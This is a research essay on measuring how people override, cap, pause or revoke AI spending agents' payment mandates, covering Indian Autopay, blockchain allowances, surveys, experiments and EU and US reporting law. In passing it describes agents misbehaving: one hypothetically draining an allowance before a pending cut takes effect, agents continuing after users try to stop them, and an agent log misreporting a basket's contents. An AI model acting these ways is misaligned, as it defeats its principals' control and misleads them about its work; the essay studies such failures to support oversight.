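The cancellation controls distort the measured delay. HDFC Bank tells customers to cancel a mandate in the app where they created it. Suppose our subscriber reads the notice at 10:00 on the 9th and immediately decides to cancel. She opens Google Pay, doesn't find the mandate there, and only remembers the next morning that she signed up through PhonePe two years ago. She cancels at 09:30 on the 10th, half an hour after the debit. The log shows a completed payment and a decision delay of 24 hours 30 minutes, although she decided within an hour of the notice. People who use several payment apps will look especially slow to decide.

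This obstacle may be shrinking. NPCI has been introducing a way to move mandates between apps, though Razorpay notes that it works only where the customer's bank and app both support it. Because the rollout is gradual, banks that have joined can be compared with similar banks that have not. If the time between notice and cancellation falls only at the banks that have joined, the difference is an estimate of how long people had spent looking for the right app.

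The same change creates a risk of miscounting, because a mandate that moves from PhonePe to Google Pay receives a new mandate number. In a log organised by number, the move could look like one mandate ending and another starting. If many people moved their mandates to a popular new payment app, revocations could therefore appear to rise even though those people didn't want to stop any payments.

With Autopay payments, effect delay is harder to measure than decision delay because the debits are far apart. If a subscriber cancels on the 12th, the first refused debit may not come until the 10th of the following month, so NPCI or the bank would have to supply the time it changed the mandate's status.

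### Autopay mandates are not AI agents

Under an Autopay mandate, a business requests money on a schedule the customer has agreed to, so most debits are no surprise. A grocery agent chooses what to buy, and might place an unusual order with no notice the day before. Autopay revocation rates are therefore no guide to how often people would revoke an agent's mandate. Autopay is more useful as proof that a payment operator can run mandates with pauses, revocations and timed notices nationwide, and can publish a great deal of data about them without publishing the number of overrides.

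India may still connect agents to the same system. NPCI has been developing a Unified Agentic Protocol that would let AI agents register and make UPI payments within limits. It planned to launch the protocol in September 2026 but put it on hold pending the central bank's clearance, according to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026). The open questions include user protection and liability when agents misbehave. The delay gives NPCI time to add columns for pauses and revocations before the first agent mandate exists, which would be much easier than reconstructing the data later.

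### Which agent payments a blockchain makes public

A public blockchain is a shared ledger with copies kept on many computers. Anyone can see the individual payments on it, but usually not who made them. NPCI's system, by contrast, ties payments to identified customers, but the public sees only totals. Money on a blockchain is held in *wallets*, which are accounts controlled by secret digital keys. Each wallet has a public address.

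The best-known way for agents to make these payments is x402, named after the web's little-used error code 402, "Payment Required". *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, describes how it works. An agent asks an online service for something, such as a weather forecast. The service replies with a price, a currency and an address to pay. The agent repeats its request with a payment or proof of payment attached, and the service sends the forecast.

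One way an owner can authorise such spending is through a *token allowance*, which lets another address take up to a fixed amount from the owner's wallet. The allowance is the closest thing on a blockchain to a spending mandate, and its public record is unusually good.

| Event | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Payment made directly on the blockchain | Payer's and recipient's addresses, amount and time |
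| Owner grants, changes or withdraws an allowance | Owner's address, spender's address, new amount and time |
| Owner signs a permission that nobody has submitted | Nothing |
| Many small payments settled later as one | Only the settlement |
| Agent provider enforces a limit in its own software | Nothing |

To count overrides, a researcher would collect the allowances granted to addresses known to belong to agents and calculate how much of each was unspent at every moment. For example, the household with the $600 grocery budget might now pay in a digital token worth one dollar.

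| Date | Public event | Allowance left | How to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Owner sets the allowance to $600 | $600 | Original grant |
| 2–14 March | Agent spends $240 | $360 | Ordinary use |
| 15 March | Owner sets the allowance to $60 | $60 | Cap |
| 20 March | Owner sets the allowance to $0 | $0 | Revocation or pause |
| 27 March | Owner sets the allowance to $60 | $60 | Shows that the 20 March change was a pause |

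The cap on 15 March is the same change as in the AP2 example, where a new $60 mandate could be mistaken for a separate errand. Here it is clearly a reduction, because the new allowance replaces the old one. But the researcher must compare the new allowance with what remained of the old one, not with the original grant. If the agent had spent $580 of the original $600 and the owner then set the allowance to $300, the new allowance would be lower than the original, but the agent could spend $280 more than it could just before the change.

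Some tokens also publish a new allowance record after every purchase, showing the reduced balance. These records are not caps, and neither are the mandates that AP2 agents narrow after a purchase.

The ledger also shows when a withdrawal of spending permission took effect, but not when the owner pressed the button. The agent can still spend in between. If it noticed a pending cut in its allowance from $360 to $60, it could take the $360 first and then the $60, for a total of $420. The ledger doesn't record alerts, so it can't be used to measure how long owners took to notice a problem or decide to act.

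### Most x402 payments may leave no allowance to withdraw

Not all payments rely on an allowance. With x402, the agent can sign permission for a single transfer, which a company called a *facilitator* then submits to the blockchain. The payment is public, but the owner may have no standing allowance to reduce. She can instead stop refilling the agent's wallet, which leaves no record on the ledger, or move the remaining money elsewhere, which appears as an ordinary transfer.

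Facilitators can also make user counts too low. A single facilitator may submit payments for thousands of agents, so the count has to use the address the money came from, not the address that submitted the payment.

Other designs put the rules in the wallet. Zhang and colleagues describe programmable wallets that check each payment against conditions such as a cumulative budget or a maximum number of payments in a given period. If the wallet stores its rules on the blockchain, a change to them may be visible, but wallets record such changes in different ways, so the researcher has to learn how each one works. If a provider's server checks the budget before the agent signs anything, outsiders see only the payments that passed.

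Settling payments in batches reduces the number of payments on the public record, which inflates the override rate per payment. An agent that buys 500 forecasts at one cent each and settles once will appear to have made a single $5 payment. If a person overrides one of those purchases, the record will show a rate of 1 per payment when the actual rate is 1 per 500 purchases. Money spent is a safer denominator here because the total is $5 either way.

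### Wallets are not people, and withdrawals are not always decisions

One person can hold many wallets, and a company may create a new one for each task. If it funds 200 wallets with $5 each and abandons them when the tasks are done, the ledger will show 200 grants of money and no revocations. If the same company used one wallet with an allowance, it might revoke that allowance once a month. A researcher can group wallets funded from the same address, but this would also group unrelated customers of the same cryptocurrency exchange.

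A withdrawn allowance also doesn't show that a person intervened. The owner may have pressed a button, her wallet software may reset every allowance to zero after each job, or a security tool may withdraw thousands of allowances after news of a hack. These all produce the same kind of record, because the ledger shows which key signed but not what prompted the signature. Withdrawals that always come two seconds after a purchase are almost certainly automatic, and those that cluster in the daytime hours of one country are more likely to come from people. But a program can be set to run in the daytime, so timing is never conclusive evidence.

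Some of the traffic is artificial. Developers test their services with real but tiny payments, and some operators have reasons to pay themselves. Zhang and colleagues describe systems that help agents find services by ranking each service on the payments it has received, treating each payment as a recommendation. These systems weight payments by the quality of the payer, which makes cheating harder, but a service could still try to improve its ranking by sending money in circles between its own wallets.

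Test payments and circular transfers make owners look more passive than they are. If a blockchain records 1 million agent payments and 2,000 withdrawn allowances, the apparent rate is 2 withdrawals per 1,000 payments. But if 600,000 of those payments were tests or circular transfers and all the withdrawals were genuine, the true rate would be 5 per 1,000.

A reliable count of genuine x402 use in 2026 is hard to find, and raw transaction totals can't replace it. To estimate genuine use, a researcher could first remove payments whose money soon returns to the payer, then payments between wallets with a common source of funds, and finally long runs of identical payments at fixed intervals. Each filter will also remove some real customers. An agent that buys a weather forecast every hour at the same price looks much like a test script, so a careful researcher would publish the totals before and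 after each filter.

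## Surveys, controlled experiments and records donated by users

Logs and ledgers can show that payments stopped, but not whether the principal wanted the goods or noticed a mistake. To learn that, researchers can survey principals, watch them supervise an agent in an experiment, or ask them to donate copies of their records. None of these methods requires a company's permission, although donated records depend on companies answering customers' requests for their data.

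### Surveys mostly measure willingness

*The AI-Powered Shopper Has Arrived* (PYMNTS Intelligence, 2026) reports that 56% of consumers would let an AI agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let one authorise payments. The survey covered 5,841 people in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. Visa Acceptance Solutions commissioned it, and Visa has a commercial interest in agent payments, though PYMNTS Intelligence kept editorial control.

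The combined figures mostly describe Americans. In a companion report, PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Agentic Commerce Deep Dive* (2026), 31% of US consumers would not accept autonomous agents under any conditions, compared with 12% in Brazil and 9% in the Emirates. The overall figure was 26%, which implies that US consumers have roughly three-quarters of the weight in the combined results.

The companion report also contains a different 37%, the share of people who want to approve every purchase before it goes through. Another figure, 33%, is the share who want to be able to turn the agent on or off at any time. Answers about other controls depend on the question. When asked what would make them comfortable with an autonomous agent, 28% of people chose the ability to set spending limits, but elsewhere 36% would cap what an agent may spend on its own.

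None of these answers shows what people do once an agent has their money. People may insist on an off switch and never use it, or first look for one when a purchase arrives. The word "override" can also mislead. NMI, a US payments company, reports that 70% of consumers find it important to be able to review or override an AI's decision before a purchase. Much of that would be ordinary approval, where the person has not given the agent a mandate that could be overridden.

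Few people have any overrides to report yet. NMI surveyed 1,000 US adults, and according to the headline in The Paypers, 11% of US shoppers complete AI purchases. A survey of that size would reach about 110 people who had done so, and fewer who had given an agent a standing mandate. If 11 of the 110 had ever revoked an agent's authority, the estimate would be 10%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 17%, even if everyone remembered correctly.

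Questions about a specific recent event are more useful than questions about attitudes. PYMNTS Intelligence asked about problems with people's latest purchase, and 16% of US shoppers reported an unexpected charge. A survey on agents could ask, "After your agent's last purchase, did you lower its limit, pause it or switch it off?" It should also ask whether people froze a card or deliberately let a mandate lapse, because the agent provider may have no record of either.

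### People forget what their agents did

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific failure. The participants then read short scenarios, each illustrating one of 23 kinds of failure, and said whether they had experienced it. At least one participant had experienced each kind, but the unprompted answers had covered only 14. How often people mentioned a failure unprompted was practically uncorrelated with how many recognised it later (−0.06). For example, thirteen of 16 people recognised excessive flattery, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

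The study was not about payments, and nearly half of the participants worked in software engineering. Still, it suggests that a survey that asks "Have you ever stopped your agent?" will miss many small overrides. Giving people examples should help, but it can also produce false positives if they mistake a vaguely similar event for the one in the question.

Survey answers will leave out some mistakes however good the question is, because people can't report a problem they never noticed, such as a duplicate payment. Participants rated the more serious failures as harder to notice.

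Remembered delays are probably even less reliable. The parent may recall that she switched the agent off "that afternoon", but she is unlikely to know that the alert arrived at 09:02 and that she opened it at 13:56. She may also remember when she got angry rather than when the agent made the purchase. Survey researchers could instead ask her to open the app and copy the times, which is close to asking her to donate a record.

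### Planted errors reveal what people miss

Override logs don't record how often an agent makes errors, but an experimenter who plants the errors knows the rate. If the experimenter plants 200 errors and people stop 80, the detection share is 40%. The experimenter can also measure how often people reject purchases that had no errors.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight answers from a web agent, half of them wrong. The errors came from real runs, which the researchers selected so that they would know the right answers. Participants saw half of the answers in a standard display of the agent's steps and half in a new one that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

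| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were right | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed one (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught 54% of errors with either version of the display. The new one made them slightly more accurate only because they rejected fewer correct answers. It also made them more confident when they were wrong, but they worked faster, so a company that tracked only response times would have judged it a success.

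With 24 wrong answers per display, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The times also exclude any delay before a person starts checking, and participants had a soft limit of five minutes per task.

Household shoppers would probably catch a smaller share of errors than these participants, whose only task was checking. The programmers who signed off their work in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 39% of the hidden defects, and only about 14% of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command among routine prompts. The three tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the order is consistent with people catching less when checking is a smaller part of the job. Errors were also unusually common in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, and a person who finds something wrong half the time has more reason to keep checking than a parent whose last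 50 grocery orders were fine.

### Experiments closer to shopping

An earlier study in the same paper included a shopping task, adding a pizza to an online basket. One participant also wanted garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. An experiment on spending should therefore vary whether the alert comes from the shop or the agent, because people may catch more mistakes from the shop's receipt than from the agent's account.

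In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) planted 16 kinds of manipulative design in websites, such as pre-ticked boxes and hidden information, instead of planting errors in the agent's work. Participants could watch an agent, override it and hand control back. Supervision helped them avoid the manipulative designs, but it also narrowed their attention and added mental effort. Tang and colleagues treat abandoning a task as a successful way to avoid manipulation. That makes sense for their purpose, but a spending experiment should count abandoned orders separately, because the household still lacks the goods it needed.

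People also stop agents for reasons that a researcher cannot easily build into an experiment. Participants in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) often did not mention a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent choosing something else. Some stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong, especially if it had failed at the task before. A researcher who wants the agent to attempt a clearly unwanted purchase should have each participant write down brands and price limits before the agent starts.

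### How often agents misspend

The Agent Money Benchmark, which Chen and colleagues published in November 2026, could supply realistic mistakes for such experiments. In the benchmark, an agent buys data for a task and then files an expense report. Software checks each payment against the seller's quote, the delivery and the report.

The 12 models completed 94% of the tasks that mainly tested budgeting, 85% of those that tested calculation and accounting, and 66% of those with dishonest sellers. They paid again for something they had already bought in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller asked them to, and accepted a price above the listed one in 60 of 343 cases. Results varied widely between models. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks with dishonest sellers, while GPT-6 Luna passed two.

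In the benchmark, Chen and colleagues estimate that agents wasted between $21.0 and $70.8 of every $100, depending on the model. Half of that hypothetical $100 goes on a separate set of financial research questions, and the waste includes the cost of running the model whenever its answers fall short. For Claude Fable 5.2, which wasted the least, that running cost accounts for more than $19 of the $21. The model made no payment or budget errors in the payment tasks. Multiplying a household's grocery budget by 21% would therefore not show how much an agent might misspend. BlockRun, the company behind the benchmark, also runs the gateway it used to test the models.

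No human supervised the purchases, so the benchmark measures how often agents misspend under test conditions but not how people respond. To study that response, researchers could mix receipts from the 119 runs that contained a payment or budget error with receipts from clean runs, and ask people which purchases they would stop. This would show what share of these errors people catch.

A field experiment could also measure the delays. Suppose 300 households use a grocery agent for ten weeks, and researchers plant one harmless mistake in each household's orders in a random week and refund the cost. Half the households get an alert after every purchase, and the other half get a weekly summary. If the first group catches 90 of its 150 mistakes and the second catches 45, the detection shares are 60% and 30%. Comparing the delays takes more care because most mistakes in the second group were never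 caught. The median delay for all 150 is therefore longer than the study lasted, even if the 45 households that caught theirs acted within minutes of reading the summary.

The households would have to agree to such a study in advance, and people who know a mistake may be coming will probably look harder for it. The experiment is therefore better for comparing two kinds of alert than for estimating how many mistakes an ordinary household catches.

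Experiments can also test what happens when the controls fail. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists, as one type of failure, agents that carry on after the user tries to interrupt them. A researcher could simulate an agent that ignores the first "stop" and time how long people take to notice and freeze the card instead.

### Asking households for their own records

The AP2 payment protocol splits the record of a purchase between companies, but the buyer can ask each company for her data. In the European Union, data protection law entitles people to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month. They can also request much of the data they provided as a machine-readable file. Researchers could recruit a panel of agent users, help them make these requests, and link the records for each purchase.

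| Record | What a household can usually obtain | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | A download of transactions from the bank | The time of day, and whether an agent made the payment |
| Instructions and complaints | An export of conversations from assistants such as ChatGPT | Changes made on a settings page |
| Blockchain allowances | The public ledger | Which wallets belong to the household |
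| Mandates | Whatever the agent or wallet company keeps; AP2 has no standard export | Old limits, the times of changes and who made them |
| Alerts | Messages still on the phone or in email | When the alert arrived and when somebody opened it |

An access request covers only data the company has kept, so it can't recover alert times that were never stored. Dates without times are nearly useless for measuring fast decisions. If a bank file and an agent file both give only "1 December", the delay between purchase and revocation could be ten seconds or 23 hours. From the day a member joins, the panel may need a small app that records when each alert arrives.

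A useful export would contain the same mandate, alert and payment histories as a good provider log, with all times in one time zone and mandate numbers that match those in the bank's file. Researchers could also review a random sample of purchases with members each month to estimate the error rate, but they would have to exclude any overrides that the review prompted.

### Who would join, and who would leave

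SWE-chat has shown that researchers can use donated logs to study programming agents. A spending panel would probably attract early adopters too, since members must be comfortable with both agents and data files.

A panel is likely to have a serious problem with losing members. Mittal and colleagues invited 120 people who had already passed a screening survey and offered them $25 each, and 73 completed the study. Their study took a median of 42 minutes, whereas a panel member might have to write to three companies, wait a month and repeat the process the next quarter. In data-donation studies of social media, fewer people have also handed over a file than agreed to do so.

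A permanent connection to the account would save members that work, but fewer people may accept one. When PYMNTS Intelligence asked about giving merchants' AI features access to payment data, 41% of respondents preferred to decide case by case, 26% would allow limited continuous access, 13% would allow full access and 20% would allow none. People may be more willing to share data with a university because they trust it more than a shop, or less willing because they get no discount in return.

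Dropout matters most if it is related to overrides. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agent users revoked their agent's authority last year, a true rate of 10%, and 12% of the other 900 donate records. If those who revoked have lost interest and only 5% donate, the panel contains 5 revocations among 113 members, or 4%. If they are angry and 24% donate, it contains 24 among 132, or 18%. Recruiting people when they first authorise an agent, before they have a reason to leave or complain, would avoid part of this problem.

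### Where the answers would differ from company logs

| | Override frequency | Delays | Detection share | Expected difference from a provider's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Rough | Unreliable | Cannot count unnoticed mistakes | Fewer brief pauses, but more lapsed mandates and frozen cards |
| Experiment | Only under test conditions | Precise | Yes, for the planted mistakes | More overrides and faster ones, because people expect mistakes |
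| Donated records | Good for the panel's members | As good as the recorded times | Only if members also review purchases | Overrides through several companies, but unusual users |

These differences can be informative. Suppose 12% of users in a survey say they stopped an agent in the past year, while the provider's log shows revocations by only 5%. Some respondents may have misremembered the date, but others may have frozen the card at their bank or refused to renew a mandate. Records donated by even a few dozen of those respondents would help distinguish these explanations.

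## What the law requires to be reported, and why companies hold data back

The companies that run spending agents could save researchers much of this work by publishing totals from their own logs. None appears to have done so or explained why not, so the motives described below are mostly inferences from what each company stands to gain or lose. The law could change those incentives, but the main European and US rules mostly require companies to keep records or report fraud and accidents. None of these rules requires a company to publish how often people stop an agent.

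### Why a company might stay silent

A provider that publishes how often customers revoke its mandates can be criticized whether the rate is high or low. If customers revoke 4% of its grocery mandates each month, a rival that publishes nothing can say that customers are abandoning the product. If the rate is 0.1%, critics can say that customers have stopped paying attention, and could cite how few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. A provider that publishes nothing avoids both criticisms, at least until its rivals have to publish too.

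Companies also have reason to be cautious because it is unclear who pays for an agent's mistakes. In May, the law firm Freshfields (2026) noted that there was no guidance on who is liable when an agent exceeds a customer's spending limit. Since then, different parties have tried to assign responsibility differently. Wells Fargo is telling customers that they are responsible for how their agents behave with their money (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026). The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission says businesses that use agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong (PYMNTS, *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions*, 2026). The New York enforcement attorney mentioned earlier would place the losses on AI providers.

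A detailed log can help either side in such a dispute. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, expects disputes to focus increasingly on whether the user authorised the payee, the amount and the timing, and whether auditable evidence exists. In the cat food example, the parent received an alert at 09:02 and revoked the mandate at 14:00. If the agent had bought more cat food at 11:00 and again at 14:03, the log would help the provider with the first purchase, because the provider had already warned her, and help the parent with the second, because she had already revoked the mandate.

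Publishing aggregate figures also carries a legal risk. If a provider reported that one revocation in 20 took more than an hour to take effect, a customer suing over a payment that went through after they revoked permission could argue that the provider knew about the fault.

Legal disputes give companies a reason to record overrides but little reason to publish them. In PYMNTS's *Agentic Payments Are About to Break the Meaning of an Authorized Transaction* (2026), Troy Mann of FIS, a financial technology company, says the next questions are who gave the machine permission to spend and whether the bank can prove it. A bank can answer both from one customer's file, without publishing any data on overrides.

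The data are also commercially valuable. Each refused basket shows what a customer does not want, which a provider could use to improve its agent. A rival would presumably like to know which products, shops and model versions lead to the most refusals.

Some banks may have little to publish because they are trying to keep agents out. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that major banks are moving to stop AI agents from accessing customer accounts. If a customer gives an agent her password anyway, the bank may see only an ordinary login. When she later changes the password to shut the agent out, the bank's records will show a routine password change.

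### Why some companies publish anyway

Publishing override data can win customers' trust, especially if people hesitate to give an agent money because they doubt they can stop it. The first company to publish also has a good chance of setting the definitions that others adopt. Regulators may treat a company more favorably if it can show that its stop button works.

These motives make companies more likely to publish some numbers than others. Anthropic published its approval rate and trial results when it announced automatic approval as the default, and both supported the change. Razorpay likewise published its cancellation rate with an advertisement. Each company chose what to measure and when to publish, though neither case shows that a company hid a less convenient number.

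Selective publication can mislead even if every published figure is correct. If ten equally large providers had monthly revocation rates of 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%, and only the four with the lowest rates published, the public average would be 2.5%, while the true average would be 5.5%. A provider can also make its rate look lower by dividing revocations by mandate-days instead of mandates when each mandate lasts a month. A law that made every provider publish the same measure would solve both problems.

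### Keeping, reporting and publishing are separate duties

If the law only requires a company to keep a log, the company holds the data, although a court or regulator may ask for them later. If the law requires the company to report the data, they go to an authority, which may keep them confidential. Outsiders are guaranteed access only if the law requires the data to be published.

| Rule | What the company must keep | Who receives data | What the public sees | Would an override appear? |
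|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: logs of high-risk systems | Logs, for at least six months | Authorities, on request | Nothing by default | Only if the system logs it |
| EU AI Act: serious incidents | Records for the investigation | Authorities, normally within 15 days | Nothing by default | Only as part of a serious incident |
| EU payment-fraud returns | Data behind the totals | Authorities, every six months | Totals | No |
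| New EU payment rules (not yet law) | Withdrawn and expired consents, for two years | The customer; authorities receive data still to be specified | No override figures | Yes, for some bank payments |
| EU Digital Services Act | No override log | Approved researchers, on request | The researchers' findings | If a very large platform recorded it |
| US Regulation E | Evidence of compliance, for two years | Supervisors, when they examine the bank | Nothing by default | As an order to stop a regular transfer |

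### A shopping agent may fall outside the AI Act's main duties

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. These systems must be able to record events automatically, and their providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The people who oversee such a system must be able to override its output and stop it, but the Act does not require anyone to count how often they stop it.

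Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights. A small unwanted purchase would not qualify. An incident in which an agent emptied thousands of bank accounts might, but the authority would receive only a description of what happened, without figures on how many customers had stopped their agents in time.

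These duties have not started yet. As Gardhouse and colleagues note, lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

A shopping agent also probably does not count as high-risk. A system qualifies if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas. These include education, employment, the administration of justice and some financial services such as credit scoring, but not buying groceries.

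A general assistant that also buys groceries could count as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, under draft guidelines the European Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if other materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

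Suppose one company sells an agent that only orders groceries, and another sells an assistant that orders groceries and ranks job applicants. The Act may require the second company to keep logs because its assistant ranks applicants, but it doesn't require the first to keep any. Even the second company could argue that it has to log events relevant to hiring but not a change to a grocery budget. Logs kept under the Act would therefore be a poor basis for comparing the two agents.

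The principal's own duties also depend on whether the use is personal. A company that uses a high-risk agent must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The Act exempts personal use, so a parent who uses the same agent at home does not have to keep them.

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, including reporting serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice asks them to use incident reports and user feedback when they assess large-scale risks, including loss of control. Evidence that thousands of agents kept spending after people revoked their permission to spend might be relevant to that assessment, but ordinary caps and pauses would not be.

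### Europe's new payment rules come closest to an override record

Banks and other payment companies in the EU already report fraud statistics to national authorities. In Ireland's published figures, for example, payments identified as fraudulent came to €179.04 million in 2025, up 27.2% on the year before, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026). Customers bore €84 million of the €112.7 million in losses, or about three-quarters.

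An unwanted purchase by an honest agent is not fraud, so it would not appear in fraud figures. A payment that goes through after the principal withdraws her permission might be reported as unauthorised, but the figures would not show that an agent made it or when she withdrew permission.

The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would create much better records. The April compromise text, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would require each bank to give customers a dashboard of the permissions they have granted to outside companies, including companies that can initiate repeated payments from their accounts. Customers could withdraw a permission there at any time, free of charge. The dashboard would show when they granted each permission and how long it was valid, and would keep a record of withdrawn and expired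 permissions for two years.

This would resemble the override log that AP2 lacks, but with three important gaps:

- The text puts withdrawn and expired permissions in the same record and does not explicitly require a reason or an exact time of withdrawal.
- The customer can restore a withdrawn permission within 48 hours. A permission withdrawn on Monday and restored on Tuesday was only paused, but a simple count of withdrawals would treat it as a revocation.
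- The dashboard covers companies that initiate payments directly from bank accounts, so it would miss an agent that pays with an ordinary card token.

The dashboard might also miss some agents that pay from bank accounts. The law firm Ashurst asks whether the company behind an agent would need authorisation as a payment initiation provider. If the company doesn't need it, the customer's permission might not appear on the dashboard.

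The regulation would also help record spending caps. Customers could cap the amount per payment or per period for each payment instrument, such as a card. The bank could not change these caps on its own and would have to notify the customer immediately when someone requested a change. Those notifications would give the bank a dated record of every cap. Increases requested remotely would normally take effect after four hours, but the text sets no such delay for reductions. If the agent shares the family's card, however, lowering the card's cap also restricts the parents, and the record would not show whose spending the change was meant to control.

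Under another provision, if a customer withdraws her consent to a series of payments, later payments in that series count as unauthorised, and the bank must normally refund them by the end of the next business day. A bank could count these payments if it recorded "consent already withdrawn" as the reason for refunding them. The count would be too low, because some customers would not notice the payments or ask for their money back.

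A bank that denies a payment initiation provider access to an account because of suspected fraud must report this to the authority immediately. But if the customer withdraws the provider's access, the bank has to tell only the provider, not the authority.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) could partly correct this. Banks will have to give national authorities data on outside companies' access to accounts, and the EBA will draft standards specifying which data they report and how often. It could ask for the number of withdrawn permissions, counted separately from expired ones. This looks like the most realistic way to get an official European count, though it would cover only part of the market.

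The Council adopted its position on the regulation on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, but Parliament still has to hold its second reading, according to Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*. The measures will start to apply between 18 and 21 months after publication, according to *Ue*, by the Italian news agency Radiocor, which would mean between August and November 2028 if publication came in February 2027. The EBA has 18 months from the regulation's entry into force to submit its draft reporting standards, so the first returns would probably come even later.

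The regulation could also make voluntary publication harder. It bars payment initiation providers from processing data, including non-personal data, for purposes other than the service the customer has permitted. A provider might cite this as a reason to refuse researchers even simple totals, but could not do so if the law explicitly required it to report them.

### Researchers can request data from very large platforms

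The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request internal data from online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as "very large", which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national authority, which decides whether to send the platform a formal request. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests and make their results public free of charge.

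The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. Consumer protection is one of the interests the Act lists, so a study of whether shoppers can stop an agent might qualify. If a designated marketplace ran its own shopping agent, researchers could ask for dated records of changes to the agent's spending limits and compare them with the marketplace's payment records.

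That would not show them the whole market, because banks, card networks and small agent providers fall outside this rule. ChatGPT Wallet is available only in the United States, so data on its current users would add little to a study of European risks. A platform can also ask the authority to amend a request if disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets.

### US law gives people a right to stop some payments

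Regulation E, which implements the US law on electronic transfers from bank accounts, lets a customer stop a preauthorised transfer by notifying her bank, by phone or in writing, at least three business days before the scheduled date. If a meal-kit company's next weekly debit is due on Friday 11 December, she has until Tuesday the 8th to notify the bank. If she calls on Wednesday, the bank may still stop the payment, but the rule no longer obliges it to.

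Records of stop orders under Regulation E would be a distorted measure of people's decisions, because some customers who learn about the deadline will act just before it, and others will conclude it is too late and do nothing. The bank's log also would not show when a customer first realised she wanted to stop the payment.

The larger problem is that many agent purchases fall outside this right. Regulation E defines preauthorised transfers as those that recur at "substantially regular intervals". Payments for a meal kit every Friday fit that definition, but payments by an agent that buys groceries whenever the fridge is nearly empty probably do not, even under a standing mandate. The parent can still revoke the agent's authority, but her revocation would probably not appear in a dataset of stop orders.

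Credit cards come under different rules from debit cards, and PYMNTS reports that the two give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. If an agent switched its customers from debit to credit cards, the number of disputes could change even if its purchases stayed the same.

Regulation E also requires banks to keep evidence of compliance for two years, but it does not require them to publish totals of stop orders or report them regularly to the government.

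Recent proposals in Washington focus on who may use agents and who is responsible for them. The AI Agent Act, proposed in the Senate, would force large platforms such as Amazon to admit outside agents and require the platforms' own agents to be loyal to their users, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* (2026). More competition would spread the records across more companies, so a common format for recording overrides would matter more. The duty of loyalty might also give courts a reason to examine how an agent responded when its user told it to stop.

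Congress has also begun to consider agents that move money. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) describes a September session where AI agents came up alongside new forms of digital money, and says the financial system still needs to know who sent an agent and who takes responsibility for it. A register of whom each agent acts for would supply part of the denominator for an override rate, but it would not record overrides.

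The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation E, could in principle add a reporting duty, but House Republicans have proposed changing its funding and its authority to make rules, supervise companies and enforce the law, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Rewrite CFPB Supervision and Enforcement Rules* (2026). For the next few years, a voluntary scheme may be easier to start in the United States than a federal requirement.

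### What a minimal return could contain

A regulator or an industry group could learn a lot from one page of totals each quarter. The figures below are for an invented provider.

| Item | This quarter |
|---|---|
| Mandates in force at the start | 40,000 |
| New mandates | 25,000 |
| Mandates that expired | 15,000 |
| Mandates that principals revoked | 2,000 |
| Mandates in force at the end | 48,000 |
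| Mandate-days | 4 million |
| Purchases | 600,000, worth $36 million |
| Caps | 1,200 |
| Pauses | 1,500 |
| Refusals | 6,000 of 80,000 approval requests |
| Notice delay, all purchases | Under 1 minute: 570,000; longer: 30,000 |
| Decision delay, revocations | Under 1 hour: 500; 1–24 hours: 400; over 24 hours: 200; no alert identified: 900 |
| Effect delay, revocations | Under 1 minute: 1,700; 1–10 minutes: 240; over 10 minutes: 40; unknown: 20 |
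| Payments authorised after revocation | 12, worth $900 |

The first five rows must balance, so the regulator can check them easily. If the provider had left out 500 revocations, the opening total and the changes would not add up to the closing total. The return would show 0.5 revocations per 1,000 mandate-days, or 1.2 if caps and pauses are included. Refusals are divided by the number of approval requests instead.

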